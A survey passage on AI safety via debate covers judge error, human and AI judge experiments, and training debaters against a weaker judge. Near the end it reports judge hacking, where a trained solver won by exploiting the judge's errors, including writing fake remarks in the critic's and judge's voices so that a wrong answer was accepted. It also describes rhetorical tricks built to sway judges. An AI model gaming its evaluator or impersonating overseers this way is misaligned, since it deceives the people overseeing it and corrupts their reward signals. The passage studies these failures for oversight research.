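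Errors became concentrated in this way in Irving and colleagues' 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to identify a digit from six randomly chosen inked pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing three pixels each. The judge chose whichever of the two digits seemed more likely. The researchers ran the game with all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. The honest player still won 88.9% of the time.

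Debate therefore helped this judge a great deal, but the remaining errors followed a pattern. With random pixels, the judge's mistakes were spread fairly evenly across the digits. In debate, successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and players could especially easily pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was because players could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player couldn't rule out an 8 by showing a blank space where an 8 would have ink.

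The same can happen with words. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease, but suppose most judges believe the chance is 90%. A dishonest Alice can build an argument in which this is the only false step. Bob may still lose after pointing out the false step and explaining the arithmetic. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* notes that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

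Alice can exploit the judge's errors without knowing it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. A judge's accuracy on ordinary questions is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in debates between trained debaters. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) raises the same concern about a scheme in which an AI auditor flags suspicious answers for a judge to review. Suppose the judge would be wrong about 50 of 1,000 answers, and the auditor flags 100 answers that include 40 of those 50. The judge would be 95% accurate across all 1,000 answers but only 60% accurate on the flagged ones. These rates can also change as the AI systems adapt. The scheme also sends the judge a random sample of unflagged answers, so that an auditor can't hide errors by never flagging anything.

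One could instead limit what the judge's opinion can decide. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person questions a single AI system and accepts its answer only because it passed checks, so an eloquent explanation is not enough by itself. Each check has a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance were at most 10%, three independent checks would all pass a false claim at most once in 1,000 times. But the limit has to hold even for false claims chosen to pass the checks, and three checks that share a weakness may be no better than one.

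### What a few wrong verdicts do to learning

A wrong verdict in training can cause more than one wrong answer, because the debaters learn from it. Lechner and colleagues quantify this effect for cooperating debaters. With a perfect judge, these debaters can keep their mistakes to at most *d*, the debate learning dimension. If *k* verdicts may be wrong, then for every *d* there are cases in which any debaters can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d*·*k*.

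The earlier example shows why. In it, the debaters have to find out whether any of 40 arguments persuades the judge that the answer is 1. With a perfect judge, testing the arguments two at a time takes 20 debates and leads to 10 mistakes. Now suppose the judge may overlook the crucial argument the first five times it appears. One failed test no longer rules an argument out, so the debaters have to test each one six times. The same method now takes up to 120 debates and leads to as many as 60 mistakes. The extra debates and mistakes occur even if the answer is 0 and the judge never errs, because the debaters can't tell that the judge hasn't erred.

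Ordinary online learning is much more forgiving. There, the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, although *k* of these answers may be wrong. If *L* is the number of mistakes that the best learner could be forced to make with accurate feedback, the total with inaccurate feedback is at most

*k* + O(√(*kL*) + *L*),

where O( ) hides a constant factor. With *L* = 10, *k* = 1,000 and a constant of 1, this is 1,110 mistakes. The corresponding figure for debate, *d*·*k* with *d* = 10, is 10,000. When *k* is large, each piece of wrong feedback costs an ordinary learner about one mistake, but it can cost debaters about *d*. A correct answer tells the learner what it should have said, whereas a verdict also depends on which arguments the debaters happened to try.

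Even random errors by the judge can do disproportionate damage. In another of Lechner and colleagues' examples, every question has the same answer, and the judge gives the right verdict for three of the four possible pairs of arguments. If cooperating debaters argue at random and adopt the majority of past verdicts as their answer, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many debates they hold. But suppose the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of debates, whatever the arguments. Each verdict is then right with probability ⅔ × ¾ = ½, so it carries no information, and the debaters continue to be wrong half the time.

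Lechner and colleagues built these examples to show how much damage the judge's errors can do, and real training may be less fragile. They also prove that cooperating debaters can always keep their expected mistakes to at most 16*dk*, so the damage grows at most in proportion to the judge's errors. Their results on wrong verdicts don't cover debaters who oppose each other, as they normally do in debate.

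### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Debate is meant to match a process like M, in which every branch of an argument is judged. In a forum comment, Irving points out that systematic human bias can make such a process unsafe, whatever happens in training. Irving gives the example of automated safety research, where many organisations plan to use scalable oversight and people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

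AISI proposes a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. More precisely, if *H*(*x*) is the human answer to question *x*, and μ is a probability distribution over questions, then *H*(*x*) is wrong with probability at most ε when *x* comes from μ. Bob may choose a rule *R* that marks some questions for rejection, provided that

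Pr over *x* from μ of [*R*(*x*) = 1] ≤ ε.

Whenever the debate calls for a human answer to a marked question, Bob may replace it with any answer he likes.

Bob can use this power to correct every human error, but if he is dishonest, he can falsify only a small share of the answers. Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of 101 equally weighted questions have the answer "yes", and Bob may rewrite five answers. If only 48 of the true answers are "yes" but people wrongly say "yes" to five more, her false claim would win by 53 to 48. An honest Bob corrects those five, and Alice loses. If 62 of the true answers are "yes", Alice still has 52 after people get five of them wrong and a dishonest Bob falsifies five others. But if only 53 are "yes", he can defeat her true claim. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice wins if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction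 of errors. As in Li and colleagues' protocol, true claims with only fragile support lose.

Choosing μ is difficult. If μ represents the questions people normally answer, people may be 99% accurate on it, but trained debaters could steer every debate into the 1% they get wrong. If μ instead represents the questions on which trained debates end, developers can observe it, but they must still assume that people answer those unusual questions accurately.

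Bob also can't write out a rule that covers every possible question. The post suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate, asking it whether to reject each question, and resetting it after every answer to keep it consistent. It also suggests testing Cliff on questions from μ to make sure it doesn't reject too many. Cliff would need to have thought through a great deal in advance, a problem the post doesn't solve.

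A reader objected in the comments that Bob might reject every question that matters. For example, if μ covers everything people are ever asked, all the questions about a particular bridge make up far less than 1% of it. Bob could rewrite all of them, and Alice could never show that the bridge is safe. The same reader asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One suggestion in reply was to compare ordinary judgments with those of expert teams who have more time, but this requires knowing μ. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. That would find the largest error rate the system can tolerate without becoming useless, but wouldn't show that human errors are below it.

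### Modelling what the judge believes

Developers could try to predict and correct human errors instead of limiting the damage from them. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies evaluators who misunderstand what an AI system did. For example, an evaluator might praise a cleaning robot because the floor looks clear, unaware that the robot pushed the rubbish under a sofa. Taken literally, the praise rewards hiding rubbish. If the developers know that the evaluator believed the rubbish was gone, they can infer that the evaluator values a clean room.

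This requires a model of what the evaluator believed, and even with a good model, several sets of values may fit the feedback. Lang and Forré propose a weaker condition, "belief model covering", which reduces the need for a precise model. They also tentatively suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model to mimic the evaluator's beliefs. In debate, the belief model would also have to predict how people respond to new arguments. A debater might then learn to exploit errors in the belief model as well as the judge's own errors.

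The model also has to separate the judge's errors from the judge's values. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors, but calling a judgment biased assumes some idea of what an unbiased one would be.

### When judges disagree about what is right

A moral question may have no agreed answer against which to measure a judge's error. Irving and Askell consider defining the right answer as the one a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and an awareness of their own biases, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. In principle, this would give each judge a target score. But Irving and Askell are unsure that the idea is well defined for real people, and they expect individuals and cultures to keep disagreeing even in that state. A verdict could therefore match one judge's considered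 values but not another's.

Developers could instead use majority preference as the target, but majority preferences can't always be turned into scores. Suppose a third of people rank three policies A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Scores that matched these preferences would have to satisfy *s*(A) > *s*(B) > *s*(C) > *s*(A), which is impossible. If the target were the share of people who approve of each policy, every policy would have a score, and debaters could argue about how large the shares are. The verdict would then show what people think, but someone would still have to decide whether popularity is the right standard.

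Sometimes people agree on part of the criterion. Irving and Askell mention a study that sent employers about 5,000 résumés with randomly assigned names and found that the choice of name affected who got a reply. Most people would agree that a reply shouldn't depend on the name, even though nobody can say for certain which applicants deserved one. Researchers could therefore run a debate about a résumé twice, changing only the name, and count any change in the verdict as an error.

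Where disagreement remains, Irving and Askell want AI systems to recognise it and choose an action that is acceptable either way, or leave the matter for people to discuss further. They think doing nothing is usually a safe fallback, though not always. For example, a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve left or right.

For debate, this means the judge must be willing to reward a debater for admitting ignorance. Irving and colleagues would require that debater to show that the ignorance is justified. In the holiday example, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, and Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. If judges accept claims of ignorance too readily, debaters will claim ignorance about everything, and developers will notice that debate has become useless. Debaters will give confident answers to questions that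 have no answer if judges are too reluctant to accept such claims, possibly without anyone noticing.

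## Tests of judges when the debaters are not trained

Experimenters can measure how often a judge sides with the truth by holding debates on questions whose answers they already know. In most of these experiments, the debaters are people or prompted AI models who have not been trained to win. Some researchers generate several versions of each argument and keep the most persuasive one. The results show how judges respond to these debaters' arguments, which may be less effective, or more honest, than the arguments debaters would make at equilibrium.

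### Debates about a text the judge can't read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate these questions in one or two turns. According to Kenton and colleagues, the judges did not become significantly more accurate.

Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with longer debates and experienced debaters, most of them from a university debating team. Only the debaters could read the story, and they could show the judge short quotes from it. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, in which one expert argued for an assigned answer. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which better debaters should do less often. In 52% of the consultancies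 that judges got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which better consultants should do more often. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find an advantage with AI debaters. The debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one. A program marked the quotes that really came from the story.

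| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. But an AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate may have helped mainly by supplying missing passages. These experiments are weaker evidence on whether a judge can assess an argument that is difficult even when the judge has all the evidence.

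Kenton and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with AI judges on nine sets of questions, and it beat consultancy on all of them. When the questions were about an article the judge could not see, debate also beat answering alone, except for the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. On mathematics, logic and general-knowledge questions, where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly compared with answering alone and made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. It lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B and of Gemini Pro 1.5, which was the same model as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers train them to answer questions directly.

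### People with opinions of their own

People often have strong opinions about questions that matter to them, unlike questions about an obscure science-fiction story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed true-or-false claims, such as that homemade masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. They gave an initial answer, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again. The study covered 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

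| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups about equally. The paper's headline figure is that mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy made them less accurate. They abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Among sceptics, the final difference of 4.7 points was not statistically significant. The debaters and consultants could cite reference sources, so judges may have gained partly from evidence they hadn't seen.

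*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested people on subjects they were more likely to be wrong about. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair was about US policy towards supersonic airliners in the 1970s. Someone who believes that these airliners never existed will probably choose the false statement, that the government funded exploratory research, over the true one, that it restricted an existing market. About half of the participants began with a false general belief like this. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

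The study had 507 participants across five conditions, and each took part in only one session. Debate significantly raised accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. However, the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a return to the average. In another condition, participants read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

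Confident verdicts were more often right. Among people who had read a debate on the question they were answering, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who reported at least 75% confidence. A judge who may abstain when unsure could therefore avoid many errors, but would leave more questions undecided. Combining several people's verdicts also helped. Votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time after a debate, up from 45.8% before it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other made no difference.

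### AI judges that may already know the answer

The same study repeated the experiment with AI judges. The table shows the results for judges that had no instructions about what to believe. Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
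| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Most of these models already had the facts, so debate gave them little new information and could confuse them. After the debate, all but Gemma were still far more accurate than the human judges. The paper's title contrasts how much people and AI models improved, not which judged better.

To make the models start out wrong as often as people did, the researchers instructed half of the AI judges to hold a false general belief. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% across both halves, but had almost no overall effect on Claude Sonnet 4's. Sonnet judges with a true belief improved slightly, from 91% to 93%, while those with a false belief got worse, from 13% to 8%. This is weak evidence that Sonnet resists correction, because a judge that kept its false belief may have been playing its role.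 The prompt asked each judge to answer authentically from its assigned viewpoint, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges assigned viewpoints, but got the opposite result. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time as an ordinary judge. When it took on the background and COVID-19 beliefs of a human participant, its accuracy rose to 77–79%, depending on whether the debaters knew about that persona. Assigned beliefs may have overridden the model's own knowledge in one study but not in the other. GPT-4o was also the debater, so this experiment didn't test whether a weaker model can judge a stronger one.

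The 2026 study also tested panels of AI judges. Seven copies of Sonnet were no more accurate than three, and discussion made them conform. In panels of three, a judge who alone held the correct view gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong view corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when a panel of seven included different models. These judges also had different demographic personas, so either kind of diversity could explain the improvement.

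### When a critic is worth listening to

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) investigates how judges that benefit from debate differ from those that don't. In its debates, a generator and a critic argue before a weaker judge, and the critic may agree with the generator's solution. The paper compares this with consultancy, in which the generator argues for its solution without a critic. Neither format requires the generator or critic to defend an answer it considers false.

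The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. The judge saw the full problem and the solution, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal.

The study measured judges by macro-F1. For each of the two possible labels, "correct" and "incorrect", let *h* be the number of solutions that the judge rightly gave the label, *f* the number that wrongly received it, and *m* the number that should have received it but didn't. The F1 score for that label is

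2*h*/(2*h* + *f* + *m*),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. A judge who accepts everything when 90% of the solutions are correct scores 0.95 for the label "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.47.

Debate helped three of the five pairs of models. The last two columns of the table show the share of correctly judged cases in which the judge worked through the problem itself. The final number in each Qwen and gpt-oss model name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

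| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

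Two conditions held for the three successful pairs and failed for the others. The critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when it saw only the problem and solution. The judge also treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. For example, if a critic named an input on which a program would fail, the judge could trace what the program does with that input. The unsuccessful judges often just summarised what the critic said, and checked less than they did without a critic.

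All five critics were better at checking solutions than at writing them, but that wasn't enough for a pair to succeed. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic and the judge were about equally good at checking, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening to the critic.

In the successful pairs, debate lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making the judge reject many more correct ones. When the critics made mistakes, they mostly missed errors and seldom invented them. However, nobody had trained them to win, and a critic rewarded for every rejection has more reason to invent errors.

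Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later rounds, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Dropping the later rounds would greatly reduce the computation needed to check answers by debate, although those rounds might still be useful in training.

The two conditions are plausible but not yet well established. Because they held or failed together in all five pairs, the experiment can't show whether one alone would have been enough. The successful pairs also contained the most capable models, so some other ability could explain the difference. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. Developers can still measure both conditions before they rely on a judge if they have a sample of problems with known answers.

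### Arguments designed to exploit the judge

Judges in these studies mostly faced debaters instructed to be persuasive. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* instead gave one side specific rhetorical tricks. The researchers took one ordinary debate about each of four detective stories and rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, contain more jargon, rely on logical fallacies, or anchor the reader on an early piece of information. They sometimes rewrote the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes the side accusing an innocent suspect. This produced 64 altered debates, and each of 369 participants judged one altered or original debate.

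On average, the four tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

The researchers kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side with the trick and moved none away from it, so the average covers only tricks that had already worked on at least one AI judge. Debaters in training would also keep what works, however. More importantly, the researchers left the opponent's statements unchanged. The rebuttal answered the original argument, so it couldn't point out the fallacy or explain the jargon. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to these tricks when nobody exposes them, but debate relies on the opponent to expose them.

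Exposing a trick might help judges resist it. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using a trick, and only 11% identified the trick. Those who identified the side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. They may have been more careful readers in general, so the difference doesn't show that a warning would have the same effect.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% of the time when it spoke second. The researchers attribute the difference to speaking order. But that side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the two where it spoke first may have been easier.

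### Judges who expect the AI to be right

People who supervise a capable AI system may start out trusting it. Recchia and colleagues studied this by telling 192 participants that a language model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Each participant answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, first alone and then again after talking to the model. The model's answer was right for three of the four. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers.

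Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's answer. Reading both arguments did not significantly change their overall improvement, but it made them less inclined to adopt the model's answer and more accurate on the questions where the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so it needs repeating. The result matches what Kenton and colleagues found with AI judges, which were much better at noticing a wrong answer when an opponent challenged it.

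A second study gave 106 freelancers more time. For each of 48 questions, they read the model's answer and reasons and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which the same model had written. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, again slightly less often than the model. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

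### Why the results differ

Differences in what judges could see explain much of the variation. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debate raised accuracy by 28 points over no help for both people and AI judges, because neither could answer well without the story. When nothing was hidden and AI judges already knew most of the facts, the effect of debate on their accuracy ranged from a 6-point gain to a 25-point loss. People who lacked those facts gained 16 points from the same type of debate.

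Hidden evidence isn't enough by itself, however. The judges of the detective debates hadn't read the stories either, and they were right only about half the time. This is probably because their questions were still hard with all the evidence available. QuALITY questions have clear answers for anyone who reads the story carefully, and the experiments used only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly. The answers were clear even though Michael and colleagues left out questions that a single quote might settle. In the detective debates, the researchers deliberately picked the innocent suspect whom readers of the full story had suspected most, so a judge who knew all the facts could still have accused the wrong person.

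The judge's ability also matters, but a more able judge doesn't always benefit more from debate. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, debate harmed both the weakest judge and the judge that was as strong as the debaters, perhaps because the weak judge couldn't use a good objection and the strong one didn't need it. This explanation fits the two conditions for a useful critic. It also suggests why people could benefit from debaters that know much more than they do. A person who lacks a fact may still be able to follow an argument about it, whereas a small AI model may lack the fact and be unable to follow the argument.

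Debate is meant for cases where the debaters know much more than the judge, the judge can barely follow the arguments, and nobody can reduce the evidence to a few quotes. None of these experiments combines all three conditions. The programming tasks and puzzles come closest, and debate helped only some judges on them.

### What accuracy leaves out

Most of these studies compare formats by how often the judge is right. This can mislead because accuracy depends on how often the AI system argues for the truth, which the experimenters usually control.

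In ordinary consultancy, the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. A judge who trusts every consultant is therefore right 50% of the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that when debate beats consultancy, it shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time.

Letting the consultant choose its answer creates the opposite problem. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider a judge who always believes the AI system. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time, so this judge would have been more than 90% accurate while providing no oversight. Real judges can come close to such blind trust. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, consultants that chose their own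 answer were as convincing when they were wrong as when they were right. The judges still looked accurate because the consultant was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task.

Macro-F1 partly corrects for this, since a judge who accepts every answer scores badly. But it only measures the judge's verdicts on the answers that today's models give. Using the verdict as a reward requires knowing how much a model would gain or lose by arguing for a false answer instead of a true one.

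### Measuring whether honesty pays

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring this directly. They run each question twice, once with the AI system arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Let *p*(true) be the probability that the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and *p*(false) the probability that it gives the false answer in the second. The agent score difference is

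log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

If the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. A judge who believes everything gives both a probability of 1, so the difference is 0 and honesty gives no advantage.

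When two identical debaters speak at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater is being scored, so *p*(false) equals 1 − *p*(true). Accuracy and the agent score difference then measure the same thing, and accuracy misleads mainly when it is used to compare debate with consultancy.

The COVID-19 study shows how large the effect can be. Rahman and colleagues report their consultancy results separately for truthful and untruthful consultants, so we can calculate how often each persuaded the judge. The last column shows the formula's result for these win rates.

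| Format | Truthful side wins | Untruthful side wins | Difference in points | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 84% | 63% | 21 | 0.29 |
| Debate | 70% | 30% | 40 | 0.85 |

Judges were right 70% of the time in debate and 60% in consultancy. If the consultant had told the truth 90% of the time and judges had reacted in the same way, their accuracy in consultancy would have risen to 79%, and consultancy would have looked better than debate. But the reward for lying would not have changed, because an untruthful consultant would still have won 63% of the time, compared with 30% for an untruthful debater.

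Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with calculators, as the debaters and consultants. They used a version of the score with a maximum of 2 to avoid infinite values. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37, while the judge alone scored 1.24. The judge assigned the right answer an average probability of 81% alone and about 85% after a debate in which both sides spoke at the same time. Debate therefore gave models only slightly more reason to be honest than rewarding them for agreeing with the judge's own opinion would.

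Judges who read a single argument, without any conversation, scored 1.23, far better than with consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning a consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants also had a different prompt, which told them that their arguments didn't have to be correct and that their only goal was to convince the judge. This may explain part of the gap.

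Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge limits to the measure. It averages over questions, which could obscure a few on which lying works very well. It also relies on models that lie when prompted to, and they may not lie as well as they could. A model rewarded for winning could learn over thousands of debates which false arguments a particular judge believes.

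## What happens when debaters are trained to win

A judge can become less reliable during training even if the judge itself doesn't change. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half of them correctly, and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts 450 right answers and 150 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are right.

Developers then reward the model for every answer the judge accepts. The model can increase its reward by getting more questions right or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Suppose its accuracy stays the same, but the judge comes to accept 80% of its wrong answers.

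| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the judge accepts | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 150 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 75% | 53% |
| Extra reward for a right answer | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Anyone watching only the reward would think training was going well. The last row also shows that the model now has little incentive to be right. It is judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

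The share of accepted answers that are right can hide judge hacking, because it also depends on how often the model is right. If the model had meanwhile learned to answer 70% of questions correctly, 72% of the accepted answers would be right, even though the judge would still accept most wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues therefore measure how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If the judge accepts *a* right answers and rejects *b*, and accepts *c* wrong answers and rejects *d*, the coefficient is

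(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge who guesses scores about 0. The judge in the table falls from 0.61 to 0.14.

### Early experiments with assigned sides

The first training experiments hid the story from the judge and gave each debater an answer to defend on QuALITY reading questions, so training could improve the arguments but not the answers. Anthropic (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 that each wrote one argument without seeing the opponent's, and these debaters became more convincing. When Anthropic also trained the judge on the right answers, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. But no judge became clearly more accurate as the debaters grew stronger, so the gain seems to have come from training the judge.

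Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, raised a judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points by training only the debaters. They trained a small Llama 3 model to win debates before a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had already adjusted to match human verdicts. Similar training made consultants more convincing, raising their win rate from 36% to about 50%, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

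After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, while consultants tended to quote less and repeat themselves. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the arguments to a second judge that wasn't used in training. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained against.

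However, debate helped mainly by showing the judge the evidence for both answers, and the opponent's rebuttals added little. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading side-by-side arguments from two consultants who had not seen each other's.

### Rewarding answers with a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate in its intended role, as a source of reward for a model that chooses its own answers. The model was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept fixed. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The model's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it.

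The researchers compared training with no critic, training with a critic, and training on the true answers. In the first two setups, they used the true answers only to measure the results. The judge never saw the true answers in any setup.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

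Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Its effect after the peak matters more. Without a critic, the model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, and the judge's correlation with the truth declined steadily. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak and the correlation held up for much longer. A developer who can measure accuracy can stop at the peak and would gain only 2 points from debate, but one who can't measure it doesn't know when to stop and could lose far more than that by continuing.

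The difference in peak accuracy is less certain than the statistics suggest. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They pooled three runs without a critic and four with a critic, and trained on the true answers only once.

Training with a critic was also slower. Kenton and colleagues quartered the learning rate to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice, who writes the solutions. Slower learning alone could have delayed judge hacking. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so we can't tell from them how much of the delay came from the critic.

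### What Alice and Bob learned

When Alice was trained without Bob, the critic, she learned to write comments in the voice of Bob or the judge. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. She also used an authoritative tone and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

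In one problem, a secretary always types the letter on top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, the secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Alice answered 128 because she assumed that letter 9 would arrive before the secretary typed any of the remaining letters. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might receive it after typing some of the others, so the right answer is 704. After her solution, Alice wrote made-up remarks in which Bob found no flaws and the judge approved of her logic. The real judge repeated her argument and accepted 128.

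With a real critic, Alice did not develop the habit of impersonation, though she still took shortcuts. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped, which often convinced the judge, and to complain about ambiguous wording, which rarely did. In one debate, Alice found a lower limit for a quantity and assumed it could be reached. Bob replied in under 100 words that an equation needing three positive solutions would then have only one real solution. The judge confirmed this and rejected Alice's answer. In another debate, Bob accused Alice of contradicting herself, but her solution was correct, and the judge sided with her after reworking the algebra.

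Bob's instructions made little difference. One prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and another told him to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Under both prompts, he learned to argue against almost every solution, because his reward was higher when the judge ruled against Alice.

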